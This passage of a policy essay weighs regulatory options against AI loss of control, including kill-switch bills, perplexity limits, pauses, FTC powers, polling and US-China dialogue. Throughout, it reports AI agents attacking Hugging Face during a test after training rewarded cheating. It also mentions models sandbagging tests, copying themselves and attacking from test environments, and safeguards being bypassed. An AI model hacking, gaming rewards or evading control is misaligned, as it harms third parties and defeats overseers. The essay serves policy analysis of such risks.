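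More recent figures support this criticism. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would not have covered those models. The energy secretary could propose a better definition, but it would take effect only after Congress approved it.

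Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate AI companies instead of individual models. For example, they suggest covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing general-purpose AI. The rules could then address the company's security, staff and internal use of models as well as the models. They compare AI companies to banks, whose mistakes can turn a safe investment into a risky one overnight. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because it rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

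The Hugging Face attack fits the comparison. A test of a single agent could easily have missed what a large group of agents would do together. The company was also at fault for the insecure test environment and the missed warnings, and examining the model would not have revealed either problem.

Regulating AI companies that spend above a threshold does not settle how strict the rules should be. Governments could license these companies as they license banks, or only require them to publish their safety plans. A spending threshold would also miss a company that found a much cheaper way to build frontier AI, or a group that stole a finished model. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that only five to ten American companies are at the frontier. Focusing on so few would save scarce expertise, but officials who deal with the same handful of companies every week may be especially vulnerable to regulatory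 capture.

### Emergency shutdown powers

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is meant for when prevention has failed. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack. The bill would require developers to keep the ability to slow down or switch off their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* reports that an order could follow a loss-of-control event, or unintended conduct that caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. A company that defied an emergency order could pay up to $20 million a day.

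A requirement to have an off switch is easy to defend. A company that cannot stop its own system is a danger even if it means well, and the requirement burdens developers little compared with a ban. In a statement published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argues that the requirement would also help business, because customers will trust agents with more important work if the developer can shut those agents down.

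The bill probably would not have covered the attack that prompted it. According to Broadband Breakfast, it covers an incident only if it happens outside structured testing and involves a system that the developer offers to others. The Hugging Face attack began in a test, and most of the agents were copies of an unreleased model. The operator must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. Read literally, the revenue requirement would exempt a new model when people know least about how it behaves.

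Even a broader law would not have helped much in July, because nobody knew whose agents were involved until after Hugging Face had cut them off. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, says in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the government is very unlikely to be able to use such a law immediately. He also fears that companies would do the legal minimum and stop competing to be safer. That could happen with any safety standard, but it matters less if some companies are currently doing less than the law would require.

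An off switch could end many bounded cases of loss of control, but it would not stop a model that had copied itself to computers outside its developer's reach. If hospitals and banks depended on the system, officials might be afraid to use the switch.

A government that can switch off a company's main product could abuse that power. The Cato Institute complains that the US executive can already penalise AI companies without a fixed threshold, published reasons or a way to appeal. Earlier in 2026, the administration used export controls against a leading developer, and a White House official has said it would probably do so again if a company did not "cooperate". Cato worries that a president could call a model dangerous when the real objection was that its answers were "too woke".

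This is a strong objection to unlimited discretion, but it is also a reason to pass a law. If the executive can already take a model off the market, a statute with a clear threshold and a right of appeal could restrict that power. Ya Libnan reports that Senate negotiators were considering a role for the federal courts when the government wants to block a release. In an emergency, a court might have to review a shutdown order after it takes effect, so the law could make the order expire within days unless a judge renewed it. The threshold would need careful drafting, because if the Kill Switch Act used the Hawley-Blumenthal definition of loss of control, an official could act against almost any agent that exceeded its instructions.

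On 26 November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. If that fails, he will have more influence in January, when Democrats take control of the House and he becomes the fourth-ranking member of their leadership.

### Agreed limits on capability

Audits, licences and off switches all let companies keep building more capable systems. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The proposal goes further than "Pacing the Frontier", whose signatories asked only for the tools that would make a slowdown possible.

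A shared limit could solve the problem in premise 4, that competition leads companies to do too little about the danger. A company could stop to improve its safeguards without falling behind, because its rivals would have to stop at the same point. But this works only if everyone can tell where that point is. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model assigns probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p<sub>N</sub> to the N words that actually come next, then

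perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p<sub>N</sub>)<sup>1/N</sup>

Suppose a model gives the next three words of a sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, whose cube root is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity, so an agreement would bar companies from going below a set value without better safeguards.

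Perplexity is a single number that is simple to calculate. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures four days later and offered to work with OpenAI on the idea, but he argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful results. A company that had reached the limit could use it to make its agents better at hacking or research without making them better at predicting text.

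That might even increase the danger. OpenAI found that training had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating by the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so encouraging more training of that kind would be unwise. A limit based on what agents can do, such as breaking into computers or carrying out AI research alone, would be closer to the actual risk, but those abilities would be harder to measure, especially if models can recognise the tests and deliberately do badly.

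Companies might need an antitrust exemption to agree on limits. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley rejects both an exemption and any role for AI companies in writing the rules. He has a point, since the leading companies could set a limit that suited them and kept smaller rivals from catching up. A public body could set the limit and publish the measurements instead, but it would need technical staff and would still depend on the companies for much of its information.

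### Pauses and bans

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want the law to stop development directly. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), Casar has since said a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement is a priority for the next Congress.

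Whether a pause is worthwhile depends on both the probability of disaster and how much the pause would reduce it. In the earlier example, a $1 trillion pause that removed 10% of the risk was justified only if the probability of disaster was above 10%. If the pause removed half the risk, a probability above 2% would be enough. Two people who agree that the probability is 5% can therefore disagree about a pause if one expects it to work and the other expects companies to evade it. Some advocates of an international halt admit that it would sacrifice useful technology and could give authoritarian governments opportunities for abuse, but they consider the race to superintelligence more dangerous.

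A ban also needs a precise definition of what it prohibits. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill defines superintelligence as AI that can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed people at most mental tasks, and potentially change itself in ways that could circumvent human control. It also covers AI that someone could "easily" modify to do these things. Officials can use a definition like this to study systems, but a company that could be prosecuted under it would need to know exactly what would break the law.

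Recursive self-improvement is just as hard to define. Lorica asks whether a ban would cover a coding agent that improves the software used for training, or one that runs experiments and picks the best results. A ban on all use of AI to help human researchers would outlaw tools that AI companies use every day, but a ban only on research that AI does without people would do little about the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic.

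Lorica finds it more practical to require companies to evaluate an internal model before they use it to develop the next one, although he doubts that a company's own assessment would be enough. He is less impressed by proposals to require three to nine months of public use first. Millions of people could use a model without revealing what it would do with access to its developer's research tools.

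Robin Hanson argues that even a well-defined restriction would have to keep expanding. In a September 2026 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year, with a range of threefold to thirtyfold. If costs keep falling tenfold a year, an answer that costs $1,000 today would cost $1 in three years. At threefold a year, it would cost about $37.

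As costs fall, more companies and countries can afford powerful AI, so a regulator that wants to restrict a given level of ability has to watch more of them. At first it might need to monitor only specialised chips and large data centres. Later, Hanson says, it would have to monitor other computers and much other software, because there is no clear line between AI and other computing. He thinks such regulation would in effect require a world government, since one unregulated country could undermine it.

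Hanson's figures are for the cost of using AI, which may fall faster than the cost of training it. But Ball expects any given ability to become about ten times cheaper within roughly a year, so the problem does not depend on Hanson's estimate alone.

Regulators could avoid much of this expansion by covering only the most capable systems of the day, so that older models drop out of the rules as new ones overtake them. Hanson replies that this stops working if the rules hold back the leading companies, because more and more developers would then catch up. His argument is much stronger against a permanent ban than against audits or tests that follow the frontier. It also implies that a pause would become harder to enforce each year.

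Hanson accepts that a serious enough problem can justify unreliable and damaging regulation. He doubts that AI escaping human control is that serious, or that a pause would teach anyone how to prevent it. He sees little sign that researchers are close to dramatic progress, and he notes that people usually learn to control things by working with them. One reader of his post disagreed, estimating that nearly half the risk of an unregulated race comes from foolish mistakes that companies could avoid if they took more time to apply what they already know.

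What happened at OpenAI supports the case for a short delay, because the company didn't need a scientific breakthrough to improve its monitoring after the attack. The case for a pause of several years is weaker, because nobody knows how long it would take to solve misalignment, and the restrictions would have to cover more developers each year in the meantime.

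## How does the argument fit with treating AI as an economic matter?

The main drawback of a pause or ban would be losing the benefits of AI that would otherwise be built, and many governments start from those benefits. They see AI as a source of growth, investment and jobs, and they see their task as speeding up adoption, removing obstacles for companies and dealing with ordinary consumer harms such as misleading advertising. An official who thinks this way may accept that developers could lose control of their systems, but still see a safety rule first as an economic burden that its supporters have to justify.

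### Growth-led policy

The Trump administration set out this approach in July 2025, in a plan available as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan says American companies should be "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape". It directs federal agencies to revise or repeal rules that hinder AI, and to consider a state's AI laws when deciding where to send AI funding. According to the plan, the main bottleneck is slow adoption by large organisations, so it calls for a "try-first" culture in American industry.

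The plan also accepts part of premise 2, that developers cannot yet rule out losing control. It says that technologists often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes the model's behaviour hard to predict. Bengio treats this ignorance as a reason for licences, whereas the plan calls for government research into how models work and how to control them, partly so that the armed forces can rely on AI when lives are at stake.

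In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at state AI laws. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard, on the grounds that 50 sets of rules are hard to follow, especially for start-ups. The order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. A proposed moratorium on state AI regulation had recently failed in Congress (Arroyo, *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws*, 2025). The order could not repeal a state law by itself, and California's SB 53 took effect three weeks later.

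Trump also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state laws, except those on child safety. He made no exception for laws on catastrophic risk, and the order does not mention loss of control.

Some Democrats share Republicans' concern about growth. In September 2024, California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53. The bill would have made developers submit safety plans to the attorney general and keep the ability to switch off models they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and warned against curtailing innovation. Yet he accepted premise 3, writing that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe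 before acting.

His main objection was that the bill selected models by size and cost and ignored whether they were used in risky settings. He was right that size is a poor guide, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below the computing threshold that California later adopted. But a rule based on use would also have had a gap, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, and most were copies of a model that no customer had used.

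Other governments have made similar choices. Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 focuses on computing power, data and wider use of AI. India's national guidelines of November 2025 favour responsible innovation over cautionary restraint, other things being equal, and rely mainly on existing laws. A growth-led policy can still include serious work on loss of control, as Britain's does through its AI Security Institute, but companies take part voluntarily.

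### Do safety rules slow growth?

Many people who put growth first see a trade-off between regulation and growth, because rules take time and money and so delay useful AI. The sums at stake are large. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, more than 14 times as much as a year earlier. Investors see data centre construction as a pillar of the wider US economy, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

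After the Democrats won the November midterms, Goldman Sachs warned that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned expansion in US data centre capacity (quoted in Hashim, 2026, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*). Technology stocks also fell (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026, *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*). This is good evidence that policy can affect a great deal of investment. But the threat came from limits on building data centres, which a duty to test models does not impose.

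Whether a safety rule is worth its cost can depend on the size of the loss it is meant to prevent. In early 2026, Anthropic's sales were running at about $2.7 billion a month. Suppose a compulsory test delays a new model by a month and costs the company a tenth of that month's sales, or $270 million. To justify that cost, the test would have to reduce the probability of a $1.4 billion accident, the smallest event that Stix and colleagues count as loss of control, by 19 percentage points. For a $100 trillion disaster, a reduction of about three in a million would be enough. Users would also lose something from the delay, but even if the true cost were ten times higher, the gap between the two required reductions would remain enormous.

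Trump's complaint about 50 sets of rules is strongest against laws that cover thousands of businesses using AI, such as Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which his order singles out. It is weaker against frontier safety laws, which mainly affect a few large developers and use the same incident categories in California, New York and Illinois.

The research organisation LawAI accepts that safety and innovation sometimes conflict, but argues that some policies would make AI meaningfully safer without hindering innovation much. Incident reporting is plausibly one such policy, but a long pause clearly is not, so the trade-off is a much better argument against some measures than against others.

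### Do people adopt what they trust?

Safety rules might even help growth. The Action Plan gives this idea some support. It attributes the slow adoption of AI in sectors such as healthcare partly to distrust and a lack of clear standards for managing risk, but also to complex regulation.

But many people use AI without trusting it. In a February poll by YouGov (2026), 58% of Americans had little or no trust in AI, yet 63% had used it. According to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, the share of adults who have used at least one major AI tool rose from 50% in November 2024 to 72% in the latest survey. Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers, says people adopt AI because it is useful, convenient or expected of them.

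Trust seems to matter more when AI makes important decisions. In the Rutgers survey, fewer than one in ten people would let AI decide, without oversight, who gets a job, a loan, a college place or parole, or who goes first for a medical procedure. Depending on the decision, between 45% and 54% would not use AI at all. Rules that made AI more reliable could therefore lead people to accept valuable uses they now reject, even if the rules did little to increase everyday use.

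However, more trust can also make AI less safe, because strong trust in AI systems' decisions is one cause of passive loss of control. If an official safety label persuaded hospitals to hand over more decisions to an AI system but did not make the system easier to control, it would increase adoption while reducing safety. Newsom had a related worry that SB 1047 might give the public a "false sense of security".

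### Does avoiding catastrophe come first?

Some people reject the comparison with growth because no amount of growth could compensate for losing control permanently. The AI researcher Geoffrey Irving holds a view close to this. In comments that Hashim and colleagues quote, he says that AI progress should stop now, and that Anthropic or OpenAI should begin by stopping alone, because anyone doing something very dangerous should stop even if others continue. He accepts that one company's pause could not last long.

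This view has some support, because people who permanently lost control of AI might also lose the benefits of growth. But the principle cannot be absolute, because nobody can show that a new frontier model carries no risk. A government that accepted no risk would have to forbid every new model, including any that might help cure fatal diseases. In Jones's growth models, which measure gains and losses on one scale, some risk is worth taking when the gains are large enough.

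A more workable version would set a ceiling on the risk of permanent loss of control and let governments pursue growth as long as the risk stays under it. Since nobody can yet measure that risk, officials would have to rely on rougher signs, such as whether a company can contain its agents and notice when they escape.

### What the Federal Trade Commission can reach

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has begun to apply an economic tool to the problem. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency confirmed the subpoenas in October 2026. Each runs to more than 50 pages and covers safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing, according to The News' *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The FTC also plans to question senior executives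 under oath.

Under the Federal Trade Commission Act, the agency can act against two kinds of business practice:

- A *deceptive* practice is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions.
- An *unfair* practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh.

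Deception is probably the easier case to make. If a company advertised that its agents stay within their instructions when its own tests had shown that they often don't, the FTC could act before anyone was hurt. Investigators could compare what the company promised in its marketing materials with what it knew from its incident records.

The FTC could use the ban on unfair practices against developers that contain their agents poorly. It has previously taken action against companies that failed to take reasonable measures to secure consumers' data, and it could argue that letting an agent break into other people's computers is a similar failure. Because the ban covers practices that are "likely to cause" injury, the FTC need not wait for an injury. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should be liable for harm when they instruct agents in cybersecurity tests that lead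 to hacks.

The law is also poorly suited to loss of control. A company that openly warns that its models could be catastrophic may not be deceiving anyone, however dangerous its research. A model used only inside the company has no customers who could be misled. The FTC could still call poor containment of that model unfair, but it would have to show a likely and substantial injury to consumers, and the known damage at Hugging Face was limited. The agency would also weigh that injury against benefits to consumers, which raises the trade-off between safety and growth again.

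The FTC also cannot require companies to get its approval before training a model. For a first violation of these general bans, it usually seeks an order instead of a fine, and can pursue fines if the company breaks the order. Its data security orders have often required companies to undergo regular outside assessments for many years. A similar order could subject Anthropic or OpenAI to something close to a compulsory audit, but it would not bind their competitors.

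The agency also has conflicting instructions. Under the Action Plan, officials were supposed to review its earlier investigations for legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation". In the December order, Trump asked the agency to explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs. Ferguson also belongs to a White House AI task force that seems more concerned with American leadership than with regulation, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

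### What voters want

About eight in ten American adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About as many said the same of protecting workers, but only about half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Overall, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including about three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans.

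People in that poll could call every goal important. When voters have to choose, they lean towards worrying about economic disruption rather than AI escaping human control, according to Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026). In another poll, reported in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 29% were most concerned about higher electricity costs, 24% about blackouts and 21% about job losses.

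Even people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe may not base their vote on it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll in which 27% of voters thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters put AI among their top two issues. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction did not rank AI as important. Some may doubt that their vote could affect the risk, and others may not have meant their answer very seriously.

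How important AI appears to be depends heavily on the question pollsters ask. Hashim and colleagues report the New York Times/Siena and Reuters/Ipsos figures below, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) discuss the exit poll in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*.

| Poll in 2026 | What people had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena | Name the most important issue for their vote, without a list | Under 0.5% named AI or data centres |
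| Reuters/Ipsos | Pick the most important problem facing the country | 3% picked AI |
| The Argument | Choose their top two issues | 6% chose AI |
| NBC exit poll | Rate AI and data centres as a factor in their vote | 56% called them crucial or major |
| AP-NORC | Rate the importance of the government keeping AI under human control | About 80% called it extremely or very important |

The exit poll's 56% is a poor measure of concern about loss of control, because the question combined AI with data centres and voters could name several major factors. More voters cited corruption and the cost of living.

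Poll answers about China also seem to conflict. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that in December 2025, eight in ten voters preferred careful development to rapid progress aimed at staying ahead of countries like China. Yet CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that most Americans thought the US must develop AI faster than China, but also wanted to slow AI down without stopping it. These answers can be consistent if people want the US to be both careful and ahead, but politicians could quote one poll or the other to support opposite policies.

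Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that voters approved limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November. The limits ranged from bans to zoning rules, and 21 of the measures were in Ohio, according to Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026). In an August survey that Talking Points Memo describes, 65% of Americans opposed data centres in their communities. When the researchers asked why, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry, so stricter safety rules would probably not remove most of the opposition.

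Electricity bills are more directly connected to AI than many voters' other worries. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that electricity prices rose by 6.9% in 2025 and that data centres accounted for roughly 40% of the growth in demand. Their share of the price increase could be different, because prices also depend on fuel and grid costs.

AI safety campaigners adapted to these priorities by turning an abstract fear of extinction into arguments about jobs, children's safety and data centres, according to Ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), an Israeli report on the midterms. Democrats ran 659 advertisements that mentioned data centres, compared with none between 2020 and 2024. There were exceptions, such as a Montana advertisement in which the safety researcher Paul Christiano warned of human extinction.

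Public First, a funding group that supports stricter regulation, backed 17 candidates for Congress, and ten won. The industry-backed group Leading the Future supported 48, and 41 won, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). The win rates are weak evidence of public opinion, since many of the industry group's candidates ran in safe seats.

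Hashim doubts that AI decided many votes outside local contests, but he expects the new Congress to pass tough safety standards and mandatory testing early in 2027, if Trump will sign them. Legislators have public support for regulating AI. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 65% of Americans, including majorities in both parties, said the government had done too little to regulate it.

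There is less agreement about who should be in charge. In the December Fox News poll, 28% of voters chose the technology industry, 26% state governments and 24% Congress. Democrats will also have to show results by 2028, and Irwin and colleagues argue that the party's AI policies must affect how people feel in their daily lives. Lower electricity bills would do that. A law that prevented a loss of control might do far more good, but voters would see its drawbacks and not the harm it prevented.

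## How does it fit with treating AI as a matter of national security?

Many of the officials who prioritize staying ahead of China do so because they see frontier AI as a matter of national security. To them, a model can be a weapon, since one that finds flaws in a bank's software can also help someone break in. It is a strategic asset if the country with the best models gains a military or economic lead. It is also a target, because a spy who copies a model's weights gets, for far less money, what its developer spent hundreds of millions of dollars to build. These officials want to guard against hostile governments, terrorists and criminals.

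In June 2026, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). In September he said that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). Taken literally, that makes falling behind China a greater danger than any other from AI, including losing control of it.

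### The safety institutes change their names

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit in 2023. In February 2025, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on threats such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025, the US Commerce Department turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI's tasks are largely about security, though its new name sounds economic. It tests models for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and checks foreign models for hidden backdoors.

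The British institute still tests whether models can copy themselves, so its change of name did not end its work on loss of control. But the change affected which work is easiest to defend. A minister can more easily explain why the state should test whether a model helps terrorists than why it should study whether a model has learned the wrong goal.

### Mythos and the Fable export controls

In spring 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Mythos and said it was too good at hacking for general release. Ball writes that Anthropic gave companies such as JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Microsoft access so that they could fix flaws in important software, an effort it called Project Glasswing. Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jay Powell summoned bank leaders to an urgent meeting about Mythos. Ball argues that such models are both weapons and business software.

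Anthropic then released Fable 5, a version of Mythos for the public. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said in an interview (Hendrix, 2026, *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*) that Anthropic had retrained Fable to refuse requests for help with attacks and had put a simpler filter in front of it that cuts off malicious requests.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that the company may have had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. The order followed reports that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that other available models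 could already do what the researchers had demonstrated, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed.

The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable became available again the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 stayed restricted to approved American organisations. The two sides negotiated these terms in private, so the next company cannot tell what the government will expect of it. Government agencies also treated Anthropic inconsistently. The Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk in March, while the Commerce Department had an agreement to test its models.

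The government's worry was reasonable, but export controls were a poor way to address it because they restrict access by nationality, and a trick that gets around a model's safeguards works just as well for an American criminal. The order also shut out Anthropic's foreign staff. Ball estimates that foreign nationals make up as much as half of the research staff at frontier companies, so a longer ban could have removed many of the people who work on keeping the models under control.

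Stamos thinks Anthropic partly brought this on itself by playing up how far Mythos surpassed other models. If he is right, a developer that warns the public about its own model also gives officials a reason to seize control of it, which is awkward for anyone who wants companies to be open about danger.

Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) note in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that the White House had also pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, which an Economist editorial republished by Mint identifies as GPT-5.6 Sol. Officials were therefore watching OpenAI closely just before the attack on Hugging Face, but they were focused on who could use its products, and restricting customers would not have stopped an unreleased model.

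### Where safety and security agree

Security officials and safety researchers both want to know how well a model can hack, officials because a criminal could use it and researchers because it might act unprompted. The same test of ability helps both groups, but only the researchers also need to know whether the model would attack without being told to.

Such tests are themselves dangerous, as OpenAI found, and they remain dangerous when the state runs them. In *Locked Down*, Leicht mentions that Anthropic's models have launched cyberattacks from inside the test environments of Britain's AI Security Institute.

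Protecting a model from theft also serves both national security and the goal of keeping AI under control. A thief can train away a model's refusals, and the developer can't monitor the stolen copy or switch it off. Some precautions address both risks, such as blocking large, unexplained data transfers, which could stop a spy from copying the weights or a model from copying itself.

Victims of hacking need much the same defences whether the attacker is a person or an AI agent acting on its own. At the Senate hearing on rogue agents on 30 September 2026, Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security company Dragos described an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system pointed the attacker towards the network that runs the utility's equipment, then rapidly tried thousands of password combinations. Liu reports that the attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords.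 That precaution would have worked equally well against an agent acting without human direction.

### Would slowing down hand the lead to China?

The agreement does not extend to slowing AI development. At the same hearing, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, warned that companies could put AI systems in charge of building their successors, with less and less human supervision. Senator Gary Peters, a Democrat, then said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", because the United States could fall behind if it slowed down and China did not. Senator Joni Ernst, a Republican, wanted stronger safeguards but no halt. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," she said.

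Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted the assumption behind this. He asked why a government that restricts the internet and social media so severely would suddenly let rogue agents loose in its own economy.

Some invented numbers show what their disagreement depends on. Suppose either the United States or another country will be first to build an extremely powerful AI system. A developer has a 10% chance of losing control of the system if it hurries and a 4% chance if it is careful. The United States has an 80% chance of being first if both countries go at the same speed, but only a 60% chance if it slows down alone.

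| | Someone loses control | China is first and keeps control |
|---|---|---|
| Both hurry | 10% | 18% |
| Only the US slows down | 6.4% | 36% |
| Both slow down | 4% | 19.2% |

An American developer that wins the race has the same 10% chance of losing control as a Chinese one. If the US slows down alone, the overall chance of losing control falls by 3.6 percentage points, but a Chinese lead becomes 18 points more likely. Slowing down is worthwhile to someone who thinks permanent loss of control would be more than five times as bad as a Chinese lead. Anyone who expects loss of control to cause human extinction would probably judge it that much worse, but Bessent apparently would not.

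Ernst's position is much stronger if Chinese developers are less careful than American ones. If Chinese developers had a 30% chance of losing control, an American slowdown would raise the overall risk from 14% to 14.4%, because a Chinese developer would more often be first.

Gallego's argument is about whether China would hurry. A government so keen on control would plausibly dislike agents that nobody controls. But censoring what citizens read is different from checking what a company's unreleased model does in a test, and China's 2023 rules on generative AI exempt models that companies don't offer to the public. Both countries do best on the first measure if they slow down together, so it is important to know what Beijing wants.

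### What Chinese officials say

Chinese officials agree that people could lose control of AI, but they reject the remedy American companies propose. On 14 September 2026, two days after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026). The next day, he called for stronger safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control" and for the United Nations to take the main role (Rediff, *Why China Is Pushing For International AI Governance*, 2026). Chinese authorities had just published a third version of their AI Safety Governance Framework.

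These statements are consistent if Beijing fears the technology but also suspects the people asking it to slow down. Amodei had given it some grounds for suspicion. NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* notes that he also wants the United States to keep its lead and to tighten controls on technology exports to China. To Beijing, slowing down on those terms looks like agreeing to stay behind, and the state-backed Global Times called his proposal a "Cold War playbook".

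Official statements are weak evidence of what a government does in private. Still, China has now included loss of control in three versions of its guidance, which would be odd if its government considered the idea an American trick.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two countries have begun to talk about AI. In 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Little followed until May 2026, when Xi and Donald Trump agreed in Beijing to start a government dialogue on AI. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that Bessent wanted above all to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". That goal reflects a shared security worry but does not address either country's own systems.

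The agenda widened in September, when the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that China's State Council confirmed both a day later. In a November speech, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share good methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

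The incident channel between governments could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If OpenAI's agents had attacked a Chinese power company instead of Hugging Face, Beijing might have taken it for an American military operation. Washington could use the channel to explain, but only if it knew what had happened, and in July even OpenAI did not know about its agents' attack for about a week. The channel would therefore work much better if companies had to monitor their own agents and report what they find.

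Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI always under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting includes this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would check compliance. Even a firm promise would cover only deliberate military use, not a private company losing control of a test.

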